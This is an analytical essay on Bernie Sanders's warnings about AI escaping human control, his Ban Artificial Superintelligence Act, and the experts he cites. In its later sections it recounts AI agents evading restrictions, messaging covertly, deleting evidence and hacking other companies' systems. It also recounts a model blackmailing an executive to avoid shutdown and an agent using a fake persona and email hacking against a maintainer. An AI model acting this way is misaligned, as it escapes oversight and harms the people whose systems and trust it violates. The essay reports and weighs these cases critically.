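# Bernie Sanders on superintelligence and the loss of human control over AI

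## What Sanders said about AI escaping human control in 2025

Bernie Sanders is an independent United States senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and ran for president in 2016 and 2020. His main subject for decades has been economic inequality. Gioino (2026) recalls in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he became a national figure in December 2010, when he spoke on the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours against a deal that extended tax cuts for the wealthy. In 2025 he was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and in that role he began investigating artificial intelligence. Most of what he said about AI that year dealt with jobs, wages and the billionaires who own the technology, but he also warned several times that AI might become smarter than people and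 escape their control. That warning became the basis for a bill in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Sanders usually describes it as "smarter than human beings". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its future.

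Sanders also uses "control" to mean the power that owners have over a technology. When he asks who controls AI, he usually means which people do. Such remarks are easily mistaken for evidence that he worries about AI escaping human control.

### July to November 2025

Sanders's earliest clear remarks on losing control of AI are in a July 2025 interview with the technology site Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*. The headline exaggerates how much of the interview is about loss of control, which takes up one paragraph of about 80 words. Most of his answers to the nine questions are about workers, including who gets the gains from higher productivity, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and employers who threaten to replace staff with machines. He also worried about lonely people befriending chatbots.

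Sanders raised the possibility of AI escaping human control in 2025, when Gizmodo asked whether he had talked to technology executives or experts. He said he had spoken by phone two hours earlier with one of the world's leading experts on AI, whom he would not name. That expert shared his concern, he said, but someone he had talked to the day before shared it less. He then went through the points on which such people disagree. Of those who expect AI to cause massive job losses, he said, "I tend to agree with them." On control, he said "This is not science fiction" and described very knowledgeable people who worry that "human beings will not be able to control the technology" and that AI will dominate society.

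In that paragraph, the sentence "We will not be able to control it" continues Sanders's account of what the experts fear, though it looks like a flat prediction when quoted alone. He then said that AI "may" be able to control us, called this "kind of the doomsday scenario", and attributed "some concern" about it to people in the industry. So he presented the fear as serious but did not say that he shared it, although he had just said which experts he believed about jobs. Gizmodo next asked whether he was personally optimistic or pessimistic about AI. He talked about the president, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and his hope that AI could help to wipe out poverty. If he had been preoccupied with machines taking over, he would probably have said so there.

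In October the news site Axios asked Sanders whether the government should break up OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he said yes (*Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up*, 2025). In the same interview he compared AI to an approaching meteor. Tangermann, in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI*, presents the demand as an effort to stop the company from wiping out jobs, although the meteor comparison sounds like a remark about extinction.

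On 18 November 2025 Sanders appeared at Georgetown University in Washington with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on machine learning, and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sanders's office had announced in *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that they would discuss what AI and robotics would do to the country, the world economy and the working class.

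Sanders acted mainly as the interviewer. According to *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy* in The Hoya, one of the university's student newspapers, it was Hinton who said that AI systems would try to stay in existence, seek more control to reach their goals, and talk people out of switching them off. The article quotes Sanders on inequality, working people's fear for their jobs, and how little Congress was discussing these issues. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) lists mass unemployment, chatbot companions and robot armies among the topics. It quotes Sanders as saying that the struggle is over "who controls it and who benefits from it", which refers to political control by people such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos.

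*AI*, by the event's host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, describes how the event ended. Sanders asked the students to raise their hands if AI was a positive force in their lives, and many did. He then asked who was worried about its impact, and almost every hand went up. He connected the result to the working-class audiences he meets around the country, who fear for their jobs. None of these three accounts is a transcript, and Sanders may well have asked Hinton questions about loss of control that nobody wrote down. The accounts do establish that the evening's alarming claims came from Hinton and that at least one student left frightened by them.

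The next morning, the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reported on another interview, in which Sanders told NBC News that robotic soldiers were "not all that far away". An unofficial copy of NBC's article dates the conversation to Sunday 16 November, two days before Georgetown. His worry depends on robots that obey. He argued that politicians sometimes hold back from war because they fear casualties, and that a leader who risks only machines has less reason to hold back. When he spoke of "extraordinary control" in the same interview, he meant the power of "people on top" who can read everyone's emails and listen to their calls. The interview is therefore a warning about AI, but not about losing control of it.

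### December 2025

On 2 December 2025, two weeks after Georgetown, the Guardian published Sanders's opinion article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He describes his discussion with Hinton as recent and says his October report on jobs came out "last month", so he probably finished the article in late November. It is the most deliberate of his 2025 statements, because he wrote it himself rather than responding to questions.

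Sanders mentions loss of control in it twice. The opening paragraph lists the changes that AI will bring to the economy, politics, war, the environment and how children are raised, then adds that there is "a very real fear" that "a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet". Sanders asserts that the fear exists and deserves respect, but he does not say whose fear it is. Earlier in the same paragraph he writes that AI "will transform the world" without attributing the claim to a fear or an expert, so he seems to have worded the takeover claim more carefully on purpose.

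Sanders returns to the subject near the end of the article, in the last of eight groups of questions that he promised to answer in a report to Congress. The earlier groups cover the billionaires in charge, President Trump's opposition to state regulation, jobs, democracy and privacy, human relationships, the environment, and war. In the last group, Sanders asks whether AI is "an existential threat to human control of the planet". He recalls HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that runs a spaceship and rebels against its crew, and says Hinton told him that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. He asks whether this raises the possibility that people will "lose their ability to control the planet". Finally, he asks how to stop "that extraordinary threat", and so treats the threat as real. Together the two passages make up about a tenth of the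 article.

HAL was a risky example because Sanders had spent months telling people to stop treating the loss of human control over AI as science fiction, and his only illustration of it came from a science fiction film. Still, most readers of his generation would know at once what he meant.

On 16 December Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers, the facilities that train and run AI. In *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, Davidson (2025) lists his reasons as the unregulated growth of AI and its effects on employment and children's development.

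Sanders made his last remark of the year on the subject on 28 December, in an hour-long special about AI on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). The host, Jake Tapper, asked what he was "most specifically fearful of". Sanders first said that the richest people in the world were pushing the technology for their own gain, then raised jobs and children who get their emotional support from a machine. "Maybe last, but not least", he mentioned his event with Hinton, who thinks that AI will soon be smarter than human beings. Sanders himself concluded that the science fiction fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept as people may have thought it was".

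Sanders was speaking for himself here, which was unusual among his 2025 remarks, but his claim was mild, since an idea can be less outrageous than people thought and still be unlikely. Earlier in the program, Hinton had been much blunter about the danger. Tapper went straight back to jobs, and when he later asked what Congress should do, Sanders proposed the moratorium and a serious study of AI's effects on mental health. He justified the moratorium by citing electricity bills and workers left with no income. CNN's opening trailer shows him saying "This is not science fiction", but the line is not in the network's transcript of the interview, so it is unclear what he was referring to.

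No 2025 post by Sanders on X (formerly Twitter) about losing control of AI has turned up, though he may have written one. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* describes a video in which he interviewed officials of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization, and a former OpenAI employee, who warned that AI could become more knowledgeable and powerful than humans. The magazine doesn't date the video, which may well be from 2026.

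### The Senate speeches of 2026

Sanders said "This is not science fiction" in July 2025, but used a softer phrase on CNN in December. His wording became firmer in early 2026.

On 25 February 2026, Sanders gave a speech on AI in the Senate, officially transcribed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He began much as he had in the Guardian, saying that "some very knowledgeable people" feared that what was once science fiction could soon become real, and that superintelligent AI could become "independent of human control" and threaten the human race. He then said more plainly that "human beings could actually lose control over the planet." After speaking at length about billionaires and jobs, then about work as a source of meaning and about children, he returned to the threat from AI in the first person, more directly than in his 2025 remarks: "I am deeply concerned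 about the existential threat posed by AI."

He also gave a reason for the first time. Researchers in California had told him that the companies were building the plane while flying it, with no idea what the result would look like. Experts who make AI admit that they do not fully understand how it reaches its decisions. Sanders told the Senate that he had failed physics in college and was passing on what he had heard. He still credited the central claim, "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI", to Hinton and other experts. Speaking for himself, he said AI could already lie, cheat and even blackmail, and asked what it would be able to do in ten years if nobody checked it. He called it insane to build a technology so powerful that its makers do not fully understand it.

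Loss of control also had some connection to a policy for the first time. Sanders announced a bill for a data center moratorium. His reasons included having time to make sure that AI is safe and to "prevent dangerous outcomes", as well as protecting workers, electricity bills and the environment. He also said that the United States should not race China to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

Sanders continued to rely on Hinton and other experts on the question of timing. At an appearance with Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, he said that for these experts it is "not a question of if, it's a question of when" AI becomes smarter than people, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He said they fear that AI will then "establish its independence from human control in order to protect itself".

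Sanders' warnings became more frequent as the year went on. In the spring the Wall Street Journal published his *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, with a line saying that AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race". Newspaper editors usually write such lines, so the "maybe" may not be his. In August the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released a letter to the heads of AI companies about "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control". The superintelligence bill followed on 3 September. The office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill was meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", a phrase that combines both of his meanings of control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as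 the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Sanders made his strongest statement in a Senate speech on Wednesday 2 December 2026, when he declared AI a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) has the fullest quotations but dates the speech to Tuesday. Gioino's report and a preview from that morning, *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), both date it to Wednesday. Sanders told the Senate he was "increasingly terrified" by the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He saw "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and endanger humanity's survival. He had given a similar estimate in February, a "real chance", but had then attributed it to experts rather than stating it as his own view.

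Sanders said that he was "not an expert" but listened to experts, and he quoted several researchers and company leaders. He granted that their fears might be misplaced and that AI might develop safely "for the betterment of humanity", but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." He could make this precautionary argument without predicting disaster, because it requires only that the danger be real and the potential loss enormous. Giella also reports that Sanders compared AI with everyday products. If a toy injured children, the government would investigate the manufacturer, and if a restaurant made its customers sick, the state would close it, yet Congress was allowing a product that experts warned could "potentially wipe out all of humanity".

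Sanders's emphasis had changed as much as his wording. In the Gizmodo interview, loss of control took up one paragraph of a conversation about work. Before the December speech, Curi reported that Sanders would argue that the stakes went beyond the economy to human survival, and that he was preparing to center the next political fight over AI on its existential risks. The speech still covered jobs, privacy, democracy and children. He also pointed to a recent run of outages in banking, air travel and email, which he thought might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns", although the Trump administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks. According to Giella, Sanders's existential concerns were larger than any of these.

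The declaration had no legal force because, as Gioino points out, only the president can formally declare a national emergency. No vote followed the speech, and the superintelligence bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

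## What the claim means and whether the argument holds

Sanders never laid out his warnings about superintelligence as a formal argument, but together they amount to one:

1. AI will become smarter than human beings.
2. AI of that kind could act independently of human control.
3. Nobody can now guarantee that it would not.
4. So government should act before anyone builds it.

In 2025 Sanders gave almost no reasons of his own for the first three steps. He took the prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence from Hinton, and the idea that it might then act on its own from Hinton and unnamed experts. He hardly mentioned the missing guarantee. In his Guardian article he asked how to stop the threat but did not explain why the companies' present methods might fail. He argued at length for government action, but his reasons were mostly jobs, electricity bills and children's mental health,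 so someone who thought runaway AI was nonsense could have supported nearly everything he asked of Congress that year.

In the February 2026 Senate speech, he expanded on his reasoning, saying that the people who build AI do not fully understand it, which is a reason to doubt any guarantee. To support the prediction, he cited the companies' own plans. According to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, he quoted OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He acknowledged that AI leaders might be exaggerating. The quotation is weak support in any case, because a company's ambition is poor evidence that it will succeed, and OpenAI uses that phrase to define AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence.

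Even if the first three steps are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Governments allow some new drugs and aircraft even though nobody can guarantee that those are safe either. His precautionary argument of December 2026 adds one missing step, that the possible loss is enormous. He also has to assume that an American law would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country, which some of his critics deny.

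### Loss of control and three dangers that resemble it

Sanders usually mentions loss of control alongside other fears about AI. Three of these are easy to confuse with it: a few people controlling everyone else through AI, governments fighting wars with robot soldiers, and people depending emotionally on chatbots. If every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, loss of control would disappear, but the other three dangers would remain. An owner who wants to read everyone's messages needs machines that obey, and so does a leader who is more willing to go to war because no human soldiers will die. A lonely teenager can come to rely on a chatbot that works as its maker designed it and that the maker can still switch off.

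A ban on superintelligence would leave most of these three problems unsolved, since none of them requires a machine smarter than people. Research that made AI more obedient would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would also give the billionaires Sanders criticizes a better tool.

HAL, the computer Sanders mentioned in the Guardian, is a fair example of losing control because it acts against its operators and resists being switched off. In the film, HAL kills most of the crew, without orders from anyone, after discovering that two astronauts may disconnect it.

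HAL is a poorer example of superintelligence. It runs a ship and plays good chess, but its abilities are not far beyond those of a capable officer, and the last surviving astronaut shuts it down by hand. A machine evidently does not have to be smarter than people to escape their control for a while. Greater intelligence matters more to whether people can regain it. Sanders tends not to distinguish between losing control and being unable to regain it, and the real event he has used most to make his case involved AI well short of superintelligence.

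### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, a newsletter of 3 September, Sanders (2026) described an incident at OpenAI that came to light in July. OpenAI had given extremely hard tasks to AI agents, systems that pursue a task through many steps with little human direction, and meant to keep them off the internet. More than 1,000 agents got around the restrictions and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. They cheated and deleted the evidence. They then broke into another company's computers to find out how they were being evaluated, and finally into OpenAI's own, and no agent told a human.

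Axios names the other company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and describes the setting as a safety exercise. It also reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Sanders quotes one sentence from OpenAI, which supports the core of his account. The company wrote that capable agents can now get past technical barriers, coordinate through unapproved channels, and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The sentence gives no figures and doesn't mention agents sacrificing themselves for the group. Sanders took that detail from messages that investigators uncovered. He opened the newsletter with those messages and asked readers whether heroic soldiers had written them. The messages are the weakest part of his evidence and are less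 worrying than what the agents did. Language models learn from human writing and easily produce dramatic lines, so the wording reveals little about why the agents acted.

OpenAI lost control of these agents for a time, since it could not restrain behavior it did not know about. But the loss was temporary, as the company found the breach and investigators read the messages. The agents also seem to have been cheating on an assignment, not seeking power for its own sake. So the incident is good evidence that AI can act outside human control and that a company's barriers can fail. It is only indirect evidence about superintelligence, because nobody had to defeat a system smarter than themselves.

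Ajeya Cotra, whom Sanders calls an independent investigator, drew the much more alarming conclusion that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Whether she is right depends on how hard the remaining steps are. These agents evaded people who were not looking, which is different from holding out against people who know what is happening and are trying to shut the system down. The agents did not do the latter.

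### The evidence from late 2026

The prediction that AI will become smarter than people looks better supported than it did when Sanders borrowed it from Hinton, mainly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported that leading AI companies had disclosed in September how much of the work of building its next version AI was already doing.

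The libertarian magazine Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Well-specified tasks are only part of human work, so the estimate does not show that AI will surpass people at everything. But if the acceleration continues, AI systems could surpass human ability in many fields while Congress is still debating how to define superintelligence.

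The evidence also supports the claim that nobody can guarantee control. OpenAI has conceded that agents can get around its controls. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged by early September that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. These failures do not prove that better safeguards are impossible, but Sanders's argument requires only that control is not guaranteed.

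### How "smarter than humans" became a legal definition

Sanders's newsletter defined superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond our control, so a system would have to meet both conditions. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, meeting either one is enough.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, set the first test low. It covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that only matches people is AGI. The same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. Read literally, the summary could have banned a product that had just gone on the market. The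 sponsors were also inconsistent, since their press release that day referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

They probably did not invent the phrase "match or exceed". A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have set up a federal testing program for advanced AI. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the program as assessing systems that "match or exceed human cognition across most domains". Under the bill's text, on Congress.wiki, the program would also study whether AI could "exceed human oversight or operational control" and develop options that include nationalization. A broad definition does less harm in a bill that requires testing than in one that imposes prison sentences.

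The test had apparently become stricter by the time Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, which became S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. These are paraphrases, and they differ on how many tasks a system must beat humans at, but none includes AI that merely matches people. AGI as such therefore seems to fall outside the introduced bill's first test.

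The other test covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the sponsors' summary, disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The test depends on what a system can do, regardless of who gives the orders, so it would cover an obedient system that could overthrow the government for its owner as well as a rogue one. The bill therefore addresses the danger of people using AI to take power, which Sanders tends to blur with the danger of AI acting outside human control.

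### What the bill would do

AGI could still be illegal because the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Reason and Roll Call, include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

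A separate pause would apply to advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors define this as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that measures the computing used to train a system, not its abilities. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Under that wording, a president who disliked regulation and left the department's posts empty would prolong the pause.

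After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban the technology. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on a similar bill in Britain.

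Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Objections and replies

Reason's main objection, made by Del Schlangen in November 2026, is that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' September press release, in which they stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing better AI) once without defining it.

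The objection about existing AI is hard to answer. Sanders presents the bill as a way to act before anyone builds a superintelligence, but the precursor ban would apply to systems companies are running now. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true, but it would still affect the most advanced ones. A better defense is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. The sponsors could also accept that the bill covers existing models and argue that those which hack and speed up AI research should be illegal. That position would be coherent, but much more drastic than banning a future machine.

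The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to making the ban permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports a federal AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. But he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI would leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and thinks it neglects present harms. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more powerful systems once they "demonstrate with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they can control them.

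Marcus has found a gap in Sanders's argument. If nobody can guarantee control now, that supports a ban until somebody can. A permanent ban needs the stronger claim that nobody ever will, which Sanders has not argued. Congress could repeal the law later, but Marcus argues that companies would have more reason to solve the problem if meeting a standard were enough to end the ban.

His complaint that the ban is unilateral omits the bill's instruction to the government to seek agreements abroad, though the domestic ban would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory American pause without an international deal. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping. Its representative Brendan Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined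 to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

A ban would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits, even if every country joined it. Marcus wants a law that leaves room for discovery, and Casar himself spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Rapid progress in AI strengthens this objection as much as it strengthens Sanders's prediction, because more capable systems could also bring larger benefits.

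The sponsors answer that the companies cannot be trusted to stop themselves. Their office points out that Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too dangerous, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. It says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. Casar said that leaving firms to set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. This is a persuasive argument for outside rules, which Marcus also wants, but it does not show that the rules should include a permanent ban.

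Some employees of the companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement to the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. He is making Sanders's precautionary argument while conceding the possible benefits. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which sounds closer to Marcus's long pause than to a permanent prohibition. Their support shows that some people who build AI share the fear, but a handful of signatures is too few to tell how common it is.

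When the bill came out, six weeks before the midterm elections, Sanders was already looking beyond the current Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). S. 5493 will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it, but in an interview released on 11 November Casar also proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Congress would not have to decide when a machine becomes smarter than people, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which S. 5493 does not do. Either bill would also need enough votes to override a veto or the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

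## The researchers and company leaders Sanders cited

Sanders tells audiences that he is no scientist, so the strength of his warnings about losing control of AI depends on the people he cites. In 2025 he cited Geoffrey Hinton and a few experts he did not name. During 2026 he added other researchers and even the heads of the companies he accuses of greed.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton helped to develop neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and understands better than almost anyone how they learn. His warnings also contradict his earlier beliefs. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that networks smarter than people would be a good thing (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

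His forecasting record is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he has since admitted he was wrong by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He has also underestimated progress. He told Sanders at Georgetown that 10 or 15 years earlier he would have said a machine that can answer any question in ordinary language was 30 to 50 years away.

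Sanders raised the subject of control that evening, though the student newspapers left this out. According to a partial transcript in *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), a post on the conservative commentary site Hot Air, he brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and asked whether a computer that stops taking orders is a real concern, how likely it is and what to do about it. Hinton answered the first question at length.

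Hinton began with AI agents, which must be able to set their own sub-goals. Someone who wants to get to Europe, for example, must first get to an airport, and can work on that without thinking about Europe. Hinton expects agents to find that two sub-goals help with almost any task. One is staying in existence, because an agent can't finish its work if it has been switched off. The other is gaining control. He compared agents to politicians who want to do good, discover that they need power to do it, and end up focusing on the power. People might then try to turn the system off, but Hinton thinks it will be far more persuasive than a human and will convince them, just by talking, that this would be a terrible mistake.

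This argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or to dislike people. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, an interviewer asked Hinton whether seeking control would require some form of sentience. Hinton set the question aside and gave the same explanation about sub-goals.

The evidence is strongest for the first sub-goal. Hinton said at Georgetown that AI systems had already tried to deceive people who wanted to turn them off, and had tried to copy themselves to other computers. The physicist Max Tegmark later described to Sanders an experiment in which researchers told an AI that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. The AI found emails showing that the chief executive was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife unless he called off the shutdown. Nobody had told it to use blackmail. The setting was artificial, so the result shows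 that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

At the Toronto event, Paul Christiano, who developed a common method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described a case that provides some evidence about AI persuasion. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and met resistance from the project's maintainer. It created a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email.

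Hinton concluded at Georgetown that people "can't" turn such a system off, which goes further than this evidence supports. A system can persuade only people who listen to it, so a company could leave the shutdown decision to people who never communicate with it. That would be a sensible precaution, though it would not stop an agent from deceiving other employees or hacking the controls.

Hinton argues that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He was responding to a more basic objection, that a truly intelligent machine would know that nobody who asks for help with a task wants to lose control of the world as a result. He partly agrees with it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of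 people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. At present, though, he said the main concern of these systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Christiano's account of training supports him, since training rewards a model for a high score, which it can sometimes get without doing what people wanted.

I find no gap in that reply as far as it goes, but it does not settle how much control an agent would seek.

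An agent with a small task needs very little. The danger grows as companies give agents longer and harder work, though it is hard to predict by how much. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 broke into the computers of two companies while only trying to do well on their assignments.

### The 10 to 20 percent estimate

Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster, but accounts differ on what the disaster is. On CNN in December 2025, Jake Tapper put the figure to him as the chance that AI "takes over the world". Sanders usually quotes it as the chance that AI will "wipe us out", which is a different outcome because a takeover could leave people alive.

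In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20 percent in the next 20 years. Hinton said, "More or less, yes," but added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has told Sanders that Hinton's own view is closer to 50 percent, and that he lowers the figure he gives publicly out of respect for experts who disagree.

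Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He added that rogue agents communicating with one another now existed, though they had sounded like fantasy only a few years earlier. Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis, as Hinton himself had said. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, and Huang has a financial interest in AI because AI companies need Nvidia's chips.

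Hinton's warnings grew more urgent in late 2026, though he did not raise his estimate. After a private briefing for senators that Sanders organized on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the other speakers. In October, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack. In Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. When asked whether AI might really exterminate humanity, he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance of that", but that people could still do a lot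 to prevent it.

### Company leaders become witnesses

In his December 2025 Guardian article, Sanders quoted Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on jobs, but cited only Hinton on the loss of control. On CNN that month, he again cited Musk and Gates on jobs and Hinton on control. Minutes earlier on the same program, Hinton had told Tapper that Musk shared his fear of an AI takeover, but Sanders did not mention this.

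Sanders began to use company leaders' statements differently in March 2026. The draft of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings, the part of a bill that sets out the facts behind it. The findings include Musk's forecast about jobs alongside his remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". A second list covers leaders who have called for regulation or a pause, and includes Musk's 2018 statement that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". Musk's fears were already years old when Sanders was quoting him only on jobs, so the change was in what Sanders wanted to prove.

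Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders includes both conditions, but they make the statements weaker support for his bill, which would halt construction in the United States without waiting for anyone else.

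Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offers even weaker support for a pause. In the 2023 statements Sanders quotes, Altman called for coordination among leading developers and for global regulation, neither of which is a pause. The sentence on coordination comes from a post Altman wrote with two colleagues that May. Sanders leaves out their argument, in the same post, that trying to stop superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult.

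The findings end with a statement backed by Hinton and Bengio that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. This statement is closer than the other texts to the bill Sanders introduced in September, but its prohibition would last only until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Sanders quoted this condition in March but later proposed a permanent ban.

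Sanders was less careful in his newsletter of 3 September, where he wrote that the people running the biggest AI companies now admit to "losing control" of what they make. The statements he quotes are weaker than that. Amodei had written in January that AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control", which does not mean that companies are losing control of them. More than 1,000 scientists at the leading companies had warned in July about the future, saying there was "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Musk was the most pessimistic, saying "it is unlikely" that humans will still be in control in ten years, but Sanders quotes only those three words. The best support for the claim is OpenAI's admission about its own agents, but it concerns only one company.

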